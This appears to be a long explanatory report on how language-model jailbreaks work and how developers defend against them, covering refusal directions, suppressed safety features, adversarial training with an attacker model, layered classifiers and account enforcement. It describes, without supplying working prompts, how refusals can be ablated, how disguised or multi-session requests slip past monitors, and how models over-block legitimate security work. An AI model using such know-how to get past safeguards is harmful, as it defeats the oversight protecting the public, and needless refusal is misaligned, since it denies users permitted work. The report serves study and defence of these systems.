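Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly shapes the first words of an answer. In ordinary writing, a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic opening, so once a model has begun to comply, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue.

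For example, suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, but turns back only 2% of the time after a compliant opening. In normal use it looks very safe. If an attack can make the compliant opening certain, however, the chance of a refusal drops from about 99% to 2%, even though the model's weights and the subject of the request are unchanged. (These figures are invented.)

The results of Wei and colleagues partly fit this account. With GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, encoding only the answer worked 6%, and encoding both worked 34%. They infer that whether the model refuses depends partly on the text it has already produced, which would explain why disguising the answer helps. But telling the model how to begin its answer failed on most requests to GPT-4 and all of those to Claude v1.3, so even in 2023 these models could often refuse despite such an instruction.

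*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a concern in recent research that refusal-centred training remains "shallow and brittle". If training relies on surface patterns, developers can respond by grading whole answers, including those that begin badly. OpenAI's current training method is closer to grading whole answers.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the weights can record these numbers and change them while the model runs.

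Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that have a meaning. A simple way to find one is to compare averages:

d = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

If a toy model had only two numbers per token, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, d would be (4, 0). Only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

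Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction of this kind. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), summarising the finding in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, write that removing that direction from the activations is enough to jailbreak the model completely. Someone who has the weights can therefore disable refusals without a clever prompt. Fine-tuning can also disable them. ChatGPT's users can only send text, so the finding matters to them only if some texts change the activations in a similar way.

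Ball and colleagues looked for such a push using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts on four open-weight models. For each effective type, they subtracted the activations for the plain request from those for the jailbroken version, then averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector". Vectors from very different attacks pointed in partly similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

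They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one of these vectors from the model's activations as it ran. Usually fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, even when the vector came from another type of attack. With a random vector of the same size, between 57% and 71% still succeeded, and some of the others failed only because the answers became incoherent. So the effect was specific to the jailbreak vectors, and attacks that look nothing alike seem to share part of their mechanism.

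Different jailbreaks may share a mechanism in which they make the model represent a prompt as less harmful. To test this, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then used the difference in the tested models' activations between the two versions as a "harmfulness" direction. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks moved the activations away from this direction. However, the jailbreaks that moved them furthest were not consistently the most successful, so a drop in represented harmfulness can't be the whole explanation.

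In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that the model Vicuna could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions during successful jailbreaks, though they tested only two types. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that reduced refusal while the model's activations still encoded the harmfulness of the request. Detecting harm and refusing may therefore be separate steps, and an attack could disrupt either.

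These steps don't seem to match the two failures from 2023 neatly. If they did, the model would miss the harm in cases of mismatched generalization, and would detect it but answer anyway in cases of competing objectives. In Ball and colleagues' tests, however, vectors from one category also stopped jailbreaks from the other.

### Suppressed safety features

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (October 2026), Swain and Dutta examine what fails to activate inside a model during a jailbreak. They divide the model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt, and most analyses ignore the inactive ones.

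A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt is relevant to it, or because other active features inhibit it when the prompt would otherwise activate it. Swain and Dutta call the second kind a suppressed feature. For instance, if someone recasts a forbidden request as fiction, features associated with stories may suppress a safety feature that would have contributed to a refusal.

They score each feature by its counterfactual activation potential, or CAP:

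CAP = drive × suppression × safety criticality

Drive is how strongly refused prompts push the feature towards activity, and suppression is how strongly other features inhibit it. Safety criticality is the share of refusals that turn into harmful answers when the researchers set the feature to zero. If 40 of 100 refusals turn into harmful answers, the feature's safety criticality is 0.4.

The first two terms are standardised, so an average feature scores zero and a below-average one is negative. A feature with low drive and low suppression therefore also gets a positive product, which makes a high CAP score hard to interpret without its components.

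The researchers selected 50 candidate features in each of five models and switched them off one at a time. Depending on the model, this turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance for 78% to 100% of the candidates. Switching off the most influential feature turned 82.5% of refusals into compliance.

This shows that refusals can depend on individual features, but not that jailbreaks act on them. Swain and Dutta therefore had an automated attacker rewrite refused prompts until they worked, while keeping the underlying request. On the features with the highest CAP scores, suppression rose two to four times and activity fell by up to 80%. The rewritten prompts also differed in other ways, so the drop might have been a side effect. The researchers' best evidence that suppression can cause a refusal to fail comes from a further test, in which they left the prompt alone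 and amplified only the suppressing features. Harmful compliance on related subjects increased, whereas amplifying random features had no such effect.

Their account may be compatible with a single refusal direction, since many features could contribute to one direction and a jailbreak could weaken refusal by suppressing some of them. But Swain and Dutta report that CAP separates harmful from benign prompts better than the refusal direction does.

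All the internal measurements described here come from fairly small open-weight models. Ball and colleagues studied models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and Swain and Dutta studied models with about 1 to 8 billion. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on ChatGPT, and a larger model with more elaborate safety training might spread refusal over more mechanisms. OpenAI uses detectors that read its models' internal activity, which is some indirect evidence that this activity also carries information about harm, but it doesn't show whether a single direction controls refusal in GPT-6 Astra.

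### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has changed how it trains its models to handle risky requests. A model that must either help fully or refuse handles dual-use questions badly. Someone who asks how to open a lock may be a burglar or locked out of their own flat. The model can't check which is true, but it can explain in general terms how a lock works and suggest calling a locksmith.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trains this behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reason about the written policy. In reinforcement learning, answers lose reward in proportion to how unsafe they are and gain reward for being helpful, even indirectly, such as by pointing the user to a safe alternative. Grading therefore depends more on what the answer would enable than on what the user seems to intend.

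OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained in this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and considerably more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI's controlled experiments gave similar results and are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

Safe completions should ease the problem of competing objectives, because a partial answer can earn reward for both safety and helpfulness. Mismatched generalization remains, because the model still has to detect that an answer is dangerous when it appears in an unfamiliar form. A model that gives partial answers instead of refusing also releases more information, and a patient user might combine harmless-looking pieces into something dangerous. *ALTSTEER* takes a more conservative approach, which keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

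### Training against automated attackers

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they attack a model during training and reward it for refusing. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 automated attack methods on 33 models and defences, and introduced an adversarial training method that made a model much more robust to many of the attacks. OpenAI now uses adversarial training on a far larger scale.

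People can find weaknesses but can't write enough varied attacks to train a large model, so OpenAI built an attacker model, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it by self-play against a group of defender models. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned it for resisting while still completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI has used versions of GPT-Red to generate training material since GPT-5.3, and it used the finished version for GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red internal because a public release would give everyone access to the attacks.

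GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of unfamiliar test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. After training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Because a model that does less is harder to attack, OpenAI also tested for lost abilities and needless refusals. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

These results concern prompt injection. OpenAI applied the approach to jailbreaks too, and the GPT-6 Astra system card contains the results.

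### How Astra did without its outer safeguards

OpenAI gave several models a fixed set of jailbreaks for requests about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models such as GPT-Red had written these jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI tested each model alone and published the share of jailbreaks that the model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
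|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a safety score of 0.943 on severe biology requests without this kind of attack, but it refused only about one in ten severe biology jailbreaks. The gap is large, even though the prompts and scoring differ. The same model had also resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That robustness evidently did not extend to jailbreaks, which looks like another case of mismatched generalization, this time in the adversarial training.

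The comparison favours Astra, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat its predecessors. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes this as Astra getting to "move last". OpenAI acknowledges the problem and took half of the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

Astra remains well ahead even in the worst case, where every successful attack came from the held-out attacker. It missed 1.8% of the severe biology prompts, so it would have missed 3.6% of the held-out half and refused the other 96.4%. The same calculation gives a refusal rate of 83% for cybersecurity. Astra therefore did more than memorise the attacks in its training material, although the held-out attacker may have used similar methods.

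OpenAI's multi-turn tests use attackers that probe the model over several messages and change their strategy in response to its answers, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. The grader gives worse scores to responses that could meaningfully help with the harmful request. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt the attacker's budget allows.

Astra did better than earlier models here too. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training and describes them as quite different from those it had used, so the improvement is better evidence of general robustness than results on the fixed list. But the LessWrong commentary notes that the worst-case success rate remains "far from 100%" and concludes that a determined attacker can jailbreak the model. OpenAI's automated training may help least with long conversations, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that GPT-Red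 was weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges.

### Repeated attempts

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the same two figures for cybersecurity, so both documents apparently report the same test and do not independently confirm each other.

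Both figures describe single attempts. If the model refused each attempt independently with probability r, it would refuse all n attempts with probability rⁿ. For ten attempts,

- Astra: 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41, or 41%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

In a series of ten attempts, Astra would give way at least once about 59% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always. The estimate for Astra is quite uncertain. OpenAI's 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, which puts its chance of refusing all ten attempts between 29% and 56%. To have a 90% chance of refusing 100 independent attempts, a model would need to refuse each one with a probability of about 99.9%.

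These estimates can be wrong in either direction because real attempts are not independent, and many resemble one another. In the extreme case, a model might always refuse 91.5% of the prompts in a set and never refuse the rest. Someone who picked one prompt at random and sent it ten times would have a 91.5% chance of ten refusals, not 41%. Whenever refusal rates differ between prompts, repeating a randomly chosen one succeeds less often than the formula predicts.

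But attackers can learn from a partial answer which line of attack is promising, so later attempts may have a better chance than earlier ones. They can also switch to a different class of attack, as in the 2023 experiment, where for every request at least one of 28 attacks worked. In ChatGPT, account review may end the attempts early, which the formula does not account for.

Testing models with single-message attacks can miss large differences between them. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells security products, reports that attacks limited to one message succeeded 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Over several messages, the rates rose to 24.68% and 11.16%. The models were almost equal in the single-message test, but attacks in longer conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

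The score from the fixed set also averages over prompts that automated attacks generated specifically to break models. Ordinary users who type in a forbidden question will almost always get a refusal, but r may be much lower than 0.915 against an expert with a new method.

### Whether larger models solve the problem

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that training larger models on more data would not fix either failure. They attributed competing objectives to the training objective, which a larger model would share. Mismatched generalization might get worse, because a more capable model can follow requests phrased in new ways.

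In their experiment, GPT-4's greater scale, or the additional safety training that came with it, removed some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's weaknesses and added others. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand encoded requests, and its answers to them were unclear 91% of the time. GPT-4 could read them and therefore sometimes answered. But the most effective role-play prompt succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

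OpenAI's 2026 results support the narrow claim that scaling alone is not enough. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused more of the severe violence jailbreaks than GPT-5.5 but fewer of the high-risk biology ones, and their other differences were small. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's cybersecurity capability tests, but it refused 79.8% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0%, and 81.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks, compared with 10.3%. Greater capability can't easily explain such gains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new safety-training techniques for Astra's improvement. GPT-6 Sol's figures, like Astra's, benefit from the model coming after the attacks, but it also improved in the multi-turn tests.

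GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three GPT-6 models, refused more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Wei and colleagues also made the stronger claim that neither more data nor more scale could fix the vulnerabilities left by existing safety training. The gains on the held-out prompts suggest that this was too pessimistic about data, at least if the data includes large numbers of automated attacks. Their proposed remedy, "safety-capability parity", has held up better. It means that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. GPT-Red is an attempt at something similar in training, because OpenAI can make the attacker stronger as its other models improve. The company trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of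 its largest post-training runs.

Greater ability can also help a model refuse. In otherwise identical tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. Extra reasoning may help a model recognise a disguised request, although Cisco's result is a single comparison on one model.

Astra scored lowest on the fixed set in cybersecurity, where its abilities had grown enough to reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. Wei and colleagues would have predicted roughly this result if safety training had lagged behind capability. But many cybersecurity requests are legitimate from a defender and dangerous from an attacker, so deciding what to refuse is harder for the model there than it is for a severe biology request.

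## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

When a jailbreak gets past a model's trained refusals, separate software can still block the answer. The simplest filters compare text with a fixed list. OpenAI's current filters use several models to judge what a conversation is about and what the answer would help someone do.

### The block on certain names

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". If they asked who he was, the answer broke off partway, the text already on the screen vanished and an error message appeared, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The chat then ended, and users had to open a new window to continue, as Cuthbertson (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* adds that the same thing happened if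 a prompt on any subject contained the name.

*Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists five more blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of those listed had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. In March 2023, the chatbot made up lurid claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, who settled with OpenAI out of court. Blocking a name is a crude way to stop a chatbot from making things up about someone, but it works as long as the exact name appears.

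OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the fault. In the meantime, Reddit users had speculated about a link to David Mayer de Rothschild, though there was no evidence of one.

The filter blocked far too much because it only matched a string of letters. It couldn't distinguish between the several people called David Mayer, or between a request for gossip about one of them and a request to proofread a letter he had signed. Anyone who wanted to discuss Zittrain's published work on internet governance got the same error as someone looking for a scandal.

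The block also missed the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote his name. The block covered only the consumer apps, so developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API) could still get all the names. A fixed list of names also doesn't block text that identifies a person by job or family.

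### A filter that learns from examples

OpenAI already had a more flexible filter by then, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. This small language model scores a text separately for each of several categories, such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Because it learns from labelled examples, it can detect a threat even if the wording isn't on any list.

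Examples of harmful text are hard to find because people send so little of it. A random sample of messages would contain mostly harmless text, such as recipes and homework. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which an early version of the classifier selects messages that are probably harmful or that it classifies with low confidence. People label these messages, the developers retrain the classifier, and the cycle repeats. The researchers also used GPT-3 to write artificial examples for categories with too few real ones.

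A developer who uses a classifier's scores to block messages has to choose a threshold. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, blocking everything above 0.8 might catch 80 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly block 20 of 100,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch 95 of the harmful messages but block 400 of the harmless ones. A developer who wants to spare legitimate users will choose the higher threshold and accept that 15 more harmful messages get through, because only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

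The 2022 model's categories also left a gap that no threshold could close. They covered text that is offensive or disturbing in itself, but instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure can be neither. This may be one reason why OpenAI's moderation model would have done so little against the average jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' tests. OpenAI later added categories for advice on illegal acts. The 2022 model was also trained mostly on English text, which made it less reliable in other languages.

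### The two-tier monitor

OpenAI now uses two models in sequence for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier picks out exchanges on these subjects, and a slower model checks the answers against OpenAI's threat taxonomy and blocks the high-risk ones.

The topical classifier judges only the subject, so it treats a student's question about computer viruses much like a criminal's. OpenAI calls the slower model a safety reasoner. It resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that reads a written policy and the text to be judged, then reasons about how the policy applies.

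The taxonomy lets OpenAI set stricter limits with the monitor than in refusal training. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the company used the monitor to block large-scale automated searches for software flaws, and attempts to chain several flaws into one attack, unless the user belonged to its programme for verified security specialists. These techniques are useful to defenders, so a model that always refused them would be no use to that programme, but a separate monitor can apply different rules to different accounts.

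Each tier has its own weak point. The topical classifier can miss a forbidden subject that appears in an unfamiliar form, such as an obscure language or a code. The disguised text then never reaches the safety reasoner, which might have interpreted it correctly. The safety reasoner can interpret a harmful answer correctly and still let it through if the taxonomy has no entry for that kind of harm.

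In the biological tests of GPT-5.5, the safety reasoner identified the high-priority jailbreaks that had gotten past the model's refusals. This is the best evidence that the monitor adds protection beyond the model's own refusals.

These tests were better at finding weak refusals than gaps in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological risks. OpenAI supplied some of the prompts and scoring guides, and where outside experts wrote the guides, the testers mapped them onto that taxonomy. A danger missing from the taxonomy could easily have been missing from the tests too. OpenAI also doesn't say how many jailbreaks the safety reasoner identified, so the result could rest on a handful of cases or hundreds.

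The monitor can also make up for a model that refuses less reliably. GPT-5.5 Instant, a quicker version that spends little time reasoning, did worse than earlier models on some of OpenAI's artificial biology prompts. When OpenAI repeated the evaluations with the automated monitors switched on, the scores rose significantly, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The model's safety score for sexual content had also dropped, from 0.857 to 0.806, and OpenAI relied on an additional filter to keep graphic erotic text from users.

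### Why rare events produce false alarms

A filter that classifies almost every message correctly can still be wrong about half of the messages it blocks. Suppose people send a chatbot 1 billion messages, of which 10,000 are disallowed, and a two-tier filter screens them. The first tier flags 99% of the disallowed messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The second tier confirms 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false alarms. The filter therefore blocks about 9,400 disallowed messages and about 10,000 harmless ones.

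| | Disallowed messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| First tier flags | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Second tier blocks | about 9,400 | about 10,000 |
| System lets through | about 600 | about 999,980,000 |

The first tier alone would be unusable, because only about 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct. After the second tier the share of blocks that are correct is

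9,400 / (9,400 + 10,000) ≈ 48%

This is a large improvement, but a blocked user is still slightly more likely to be innocent than not. Of the 600 misses, 100 come from the first tier and about 500 from the second.

The share of mistaken blocks depends heavily on how rare disallowed messages are. If there were 1,000 of them instead of 10,000, a filter with the same accuracy would block about 940 and still block about 10,000 harmless messages, so 91% of its blocks would be mistakes.

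The example also shows why developers don't run the more careful model on every message. By itself, with the same error rates, it would catch 9,500 disallowed messages but block 10 million harmless ones. It would also cost more to run. If a second-tier check costs 100 times as much as a first-tier check, the two tiers together cost about 1% of what the second tier would cost on all the traffic.

In a real system, the second tier may remove fewer false alarms than the example assumes, because a question from a vaccine researcher may mislead both tiers for the same reason. OpenAI's first tier also flags messages by topic rather than by harm, so it should flag far more than 0.1% of harmless messages. If 2% of the billion messages concerned biology or cybersecurity, it would pass about 20 million to the second tier. To keep false alarms at 10,000, the second tier could wrongly block only 1 in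 2,000 of these.

The misses are also not random, because someone who finds a wording that gets past both tiers can reuse it and may account for many of the 600.

### Reading the model as it writes

With GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest version of such a classifier is a weighted sum:

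score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. In the toy model from the discussion of refusal directions, harmful prompts had average activations of (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). With weights of 1 and 0 and b = −3, the harmful average scores 2 and the harmless average −2, so a threshold of zero separates them. OpenAI's classifiers may be more elaborate, but they too need little extra computation to read the activations, because the main model already computes them.

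According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these classifiers pause the answer, which resumes unless a separate check confirms that the content is harmful. A false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it, so OpenAI can use a sensitive threshold. The 2024 name filter, by contrast, erased text that the user had already started to read.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in the first tier of its monitor, alongside the older topical classifiers. If any classifier flags an exchange, the system passes it to the safety reasoner. Activation classifiers should help with disguised text, because a model usually has to work out what a coded request means before answering, and that meaning may then show up in its activations.

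However, a jailbreak might mislead an activation classifier in the same way that it weakens the model's refusal. In most of the models that Ball and colleagues examined, successful jailbreaks shifted the activations away from the direction associated with harm. Keeping the older topical classifiers provides some protection against this. OpenAI did not give activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models in that family. OpenAI uses the same safeguards for GPT-6 Luna, which presumably lacks activation classifiers too.

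OpenAI tested the whole monitor on difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic and artificial ones that experts had checked. The table gives its recall, the share of high-risk cases it flagged.

| Subject | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the others, apparently because a case counts as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks failed independently, they would together miss 12.3% × 10.3% ≈ 1.3% of the biology cases, but they missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity they would have missed about 5%, but they missed 19.4%, so checking the prompt as well as the answer caught almost no additional cases. Cybersecurity requests and answers are probably hard to classify for the same reason, since the same exploit code can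 be used for an attack or a repair.

OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure is hard to interpret by itself because "potentially harmful" covers both correct blocks and false alarms. The card gives the monitor's recall but not its false positive rate.

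OpenAI used automated red-teaming to find a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity, then tested it on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve reproducing software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about as many as it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell to 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes. The jailbreak got past the model's own refusals nearly every time, so the drop came from the safeguards outside the model.

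Long tasks like these favour the defender. An attacker may need hundreds of exchanges, and the monitor can intervene at each one, whereas it has only one chance to stop a dangerous answer that fits into a single message. If the monitor let through 98% of the steps in a 100-step task, the whole task would succeed only 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time.

The zero applies only to that jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

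### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published more about the drawbacks of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow and block, mainly concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model used this list to generate many examples of allowed and blocked prompts and answers, in different languages and styles. The researchers then trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. The answer classifier updates its judgement with every token, so it can stop an answer partway.

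In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a version of Claude without classifiers and 4.4% against a version with them. Running Claude with the classifiers took almost a quarter more computing power.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a revised design. Attackers had learned to obtain answers that look innocent unless read alongside the question, for example because harmless words stand in for dangerous ones. The new main classifier therefore reads the prompt and the answer together. To save computing power, Anthropic first runs a lightweight classifier that reads Claude's activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to the main one. OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement for GPT-5.6 half a year later.

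| | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Result against attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 automated attempts succeeded | 1 serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts by red-teamers |

The two figures on attacks measure different things, because one comes from a fixed set of machine-written prompts and the other from people looking for weaknesses. The 95.6% also isn't comparable to the 94.8% recall of OpenAI's biology monitor, since each company chose its own test cases and definition of harm. The drop in computing overhead is clearer, and at 1% it is hardly a reason to leave out such a classifier.

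Even a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500,000 refusals per billion messages. If disallowed messages were as rare as in the earlier example, nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes.

### Harm spread over many conversations

A monitor that examines one exchange at a time can miss a purpose that only becomes clear over several exchanges. Someone planning a burglary might ask about alarm systems on Monday and a building's opening hours on Thursday. Neither answer is dangerous by itself, and blocking either would annoy many people with no such plans.

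In its plans for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assumes that an attacker can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful project and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. The company made Astra's safeguards better able to take earlier conversations into account, and for users it considers high-risk, it widened the range of material that the monitors examine. It also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence with safety context, a feature that combines warning signs from different conversations.

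More context makes a pattern easier to recognise, but the wider monitoring starts only after something has marked an account as high-risk, and a careful attacker will try to avoid that. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, which gives each a shorter history. When requests arrive through another company's app, OpenAI may struggle to assemble one person's history, because many people share that company's account. OpenAI therefore lets its business customers attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else who uses the app.

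### Account enforcement

OpenAI may review an account once the monitors have flagged it often or seriously enough to reach a set threshold. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against a user even if each request was dual-use and permitted.

Short of banning an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking or withdraw only the most sensitive biological or cyber abilities. It can also invite the user to apply for one of its trusted access programmes, which makes sense for a security professional whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

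Reviewers can correct some of the classifiers' errors, but they rely on the classifiers for most of their evidence. If a jailbreak doesn't raise a flag, reviewers may have no reason to look at the account. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" for dual-use subjects because its systems may also flag valuable defensive work.

### Trusted access

A classifier can't tell a thief from an engineer if both send the same request, so OpenAI's trusted access programmes rely on evidence from outside the conversation. In its cybersecurity programme, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. For a similar programme in biology, OpenAI reviews each organisation and its intended use before admitting it.

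Members can get some of the help that the monitor blocks, but the highest-risk help remains off limits. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue, a level of access for security specialists, raised Astra's completion rate from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks like those companies commission against their own networks. On a separate set of more advanced and less restricted cyber requests, Astra completed only 3.5% even with this access.

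This arrangement shifts some of the risk from classifier errors to account misuse. A criminal who takes over a verified account gains its permissions, and a legitimate member may use the model beyond the approved purpose. OpenAI's threat model includes both risks. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and returns those who don't to standard access.

### Over-blocking

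Every layer described here sometimes blocks people who have done nothing wrong. The name filter was an early example. Cuthbertson reported that the episode raised concerns about technology companies using their platforms to censor information, although OpenAI attributed the block on David Mayer to an error. The error message gave no reason, so users couldn't tell whether they had run into censorship or a mistake.

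The complaint now comes most often from computer security, where defenders need to do much of what attackers do. OpenAI asked its Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, where GPT-5.5's safeguards might hinder defensive work. The advisers argued that much authorised research into software flaws should remain available to everyone if it concerns a person's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory setup, and if the output serves a defensive purpose such as testing a fix. They also thought that some advanced defensive techniques might be too sensitive for general release.

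These conditions are sensible, but a classifier can check only some of them. It can often detect whether the output is a repair or an attack, though usually not whether the system belongs to the user, who may simply claim that it does.

Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the additional checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. They can also affect long tasks that the model carries out on its own. Some of these interruptions come from a different monitor, which looks for unauthorised actions by the model. In ChatGPT, this monitor may prompt the user to review what the model was doing before the task continues, while a task that runs through the API stops.

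The company defends this by saying that it prefers to start with strict safeguards and loosen them as it learns from real use, because it can't take back a dangerous answer. It also argues that a model able to break into well-protected systems justifies more inconvenience than a weaker one. Since GPT-5.6, users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, have been able to easily retry a mistakenly blocked prompt on a less capable model. Those who regularly need the restricted abilities can apply for trusted access.

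Retrying on a weaker model works well for a student whose ordinary question the filter flagged, but it does little for a security researcher whose work requires the stronger one. Trusted access suits that researcher better, but it takes time, requires proof of identity and has become available only in stages. Hobbyists and independent researchers may also find it harder to qualify than large companies do.

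Outsiders also can't easily judge whether OpenAI has set its thresholds well. The company keeps some details of its safeguards confidential because attackers could use them. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy leaves users unable to check why the system blocked them. So far the restrictions seem to have tightened, both in SecureBio's biology test of Astra and in the cybersecurity defaults of GPT-6.2.

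## What can be proved about the limits of filtering

OpenAI's newer models and classifiers stop more jailbreaks than the older ones did. Three groups of researchers have tried to find out whether such improvements could ever lead to complete protection. Their theorems apply to ChatGPT only to the extent that their assumptions hold for it.

### Deciding what a text means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from a set P of permitted texts. A filter f passes on any text in P and replaces every other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal:

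f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is in P

The rule for what belongs in P can be syntactic (about the characters themselves) or semantic (about what the text conveys). A program can always check a syntactic rule, such as the 2024 block on the name "David Mayer". OpenAI's written threat categories are semantic.

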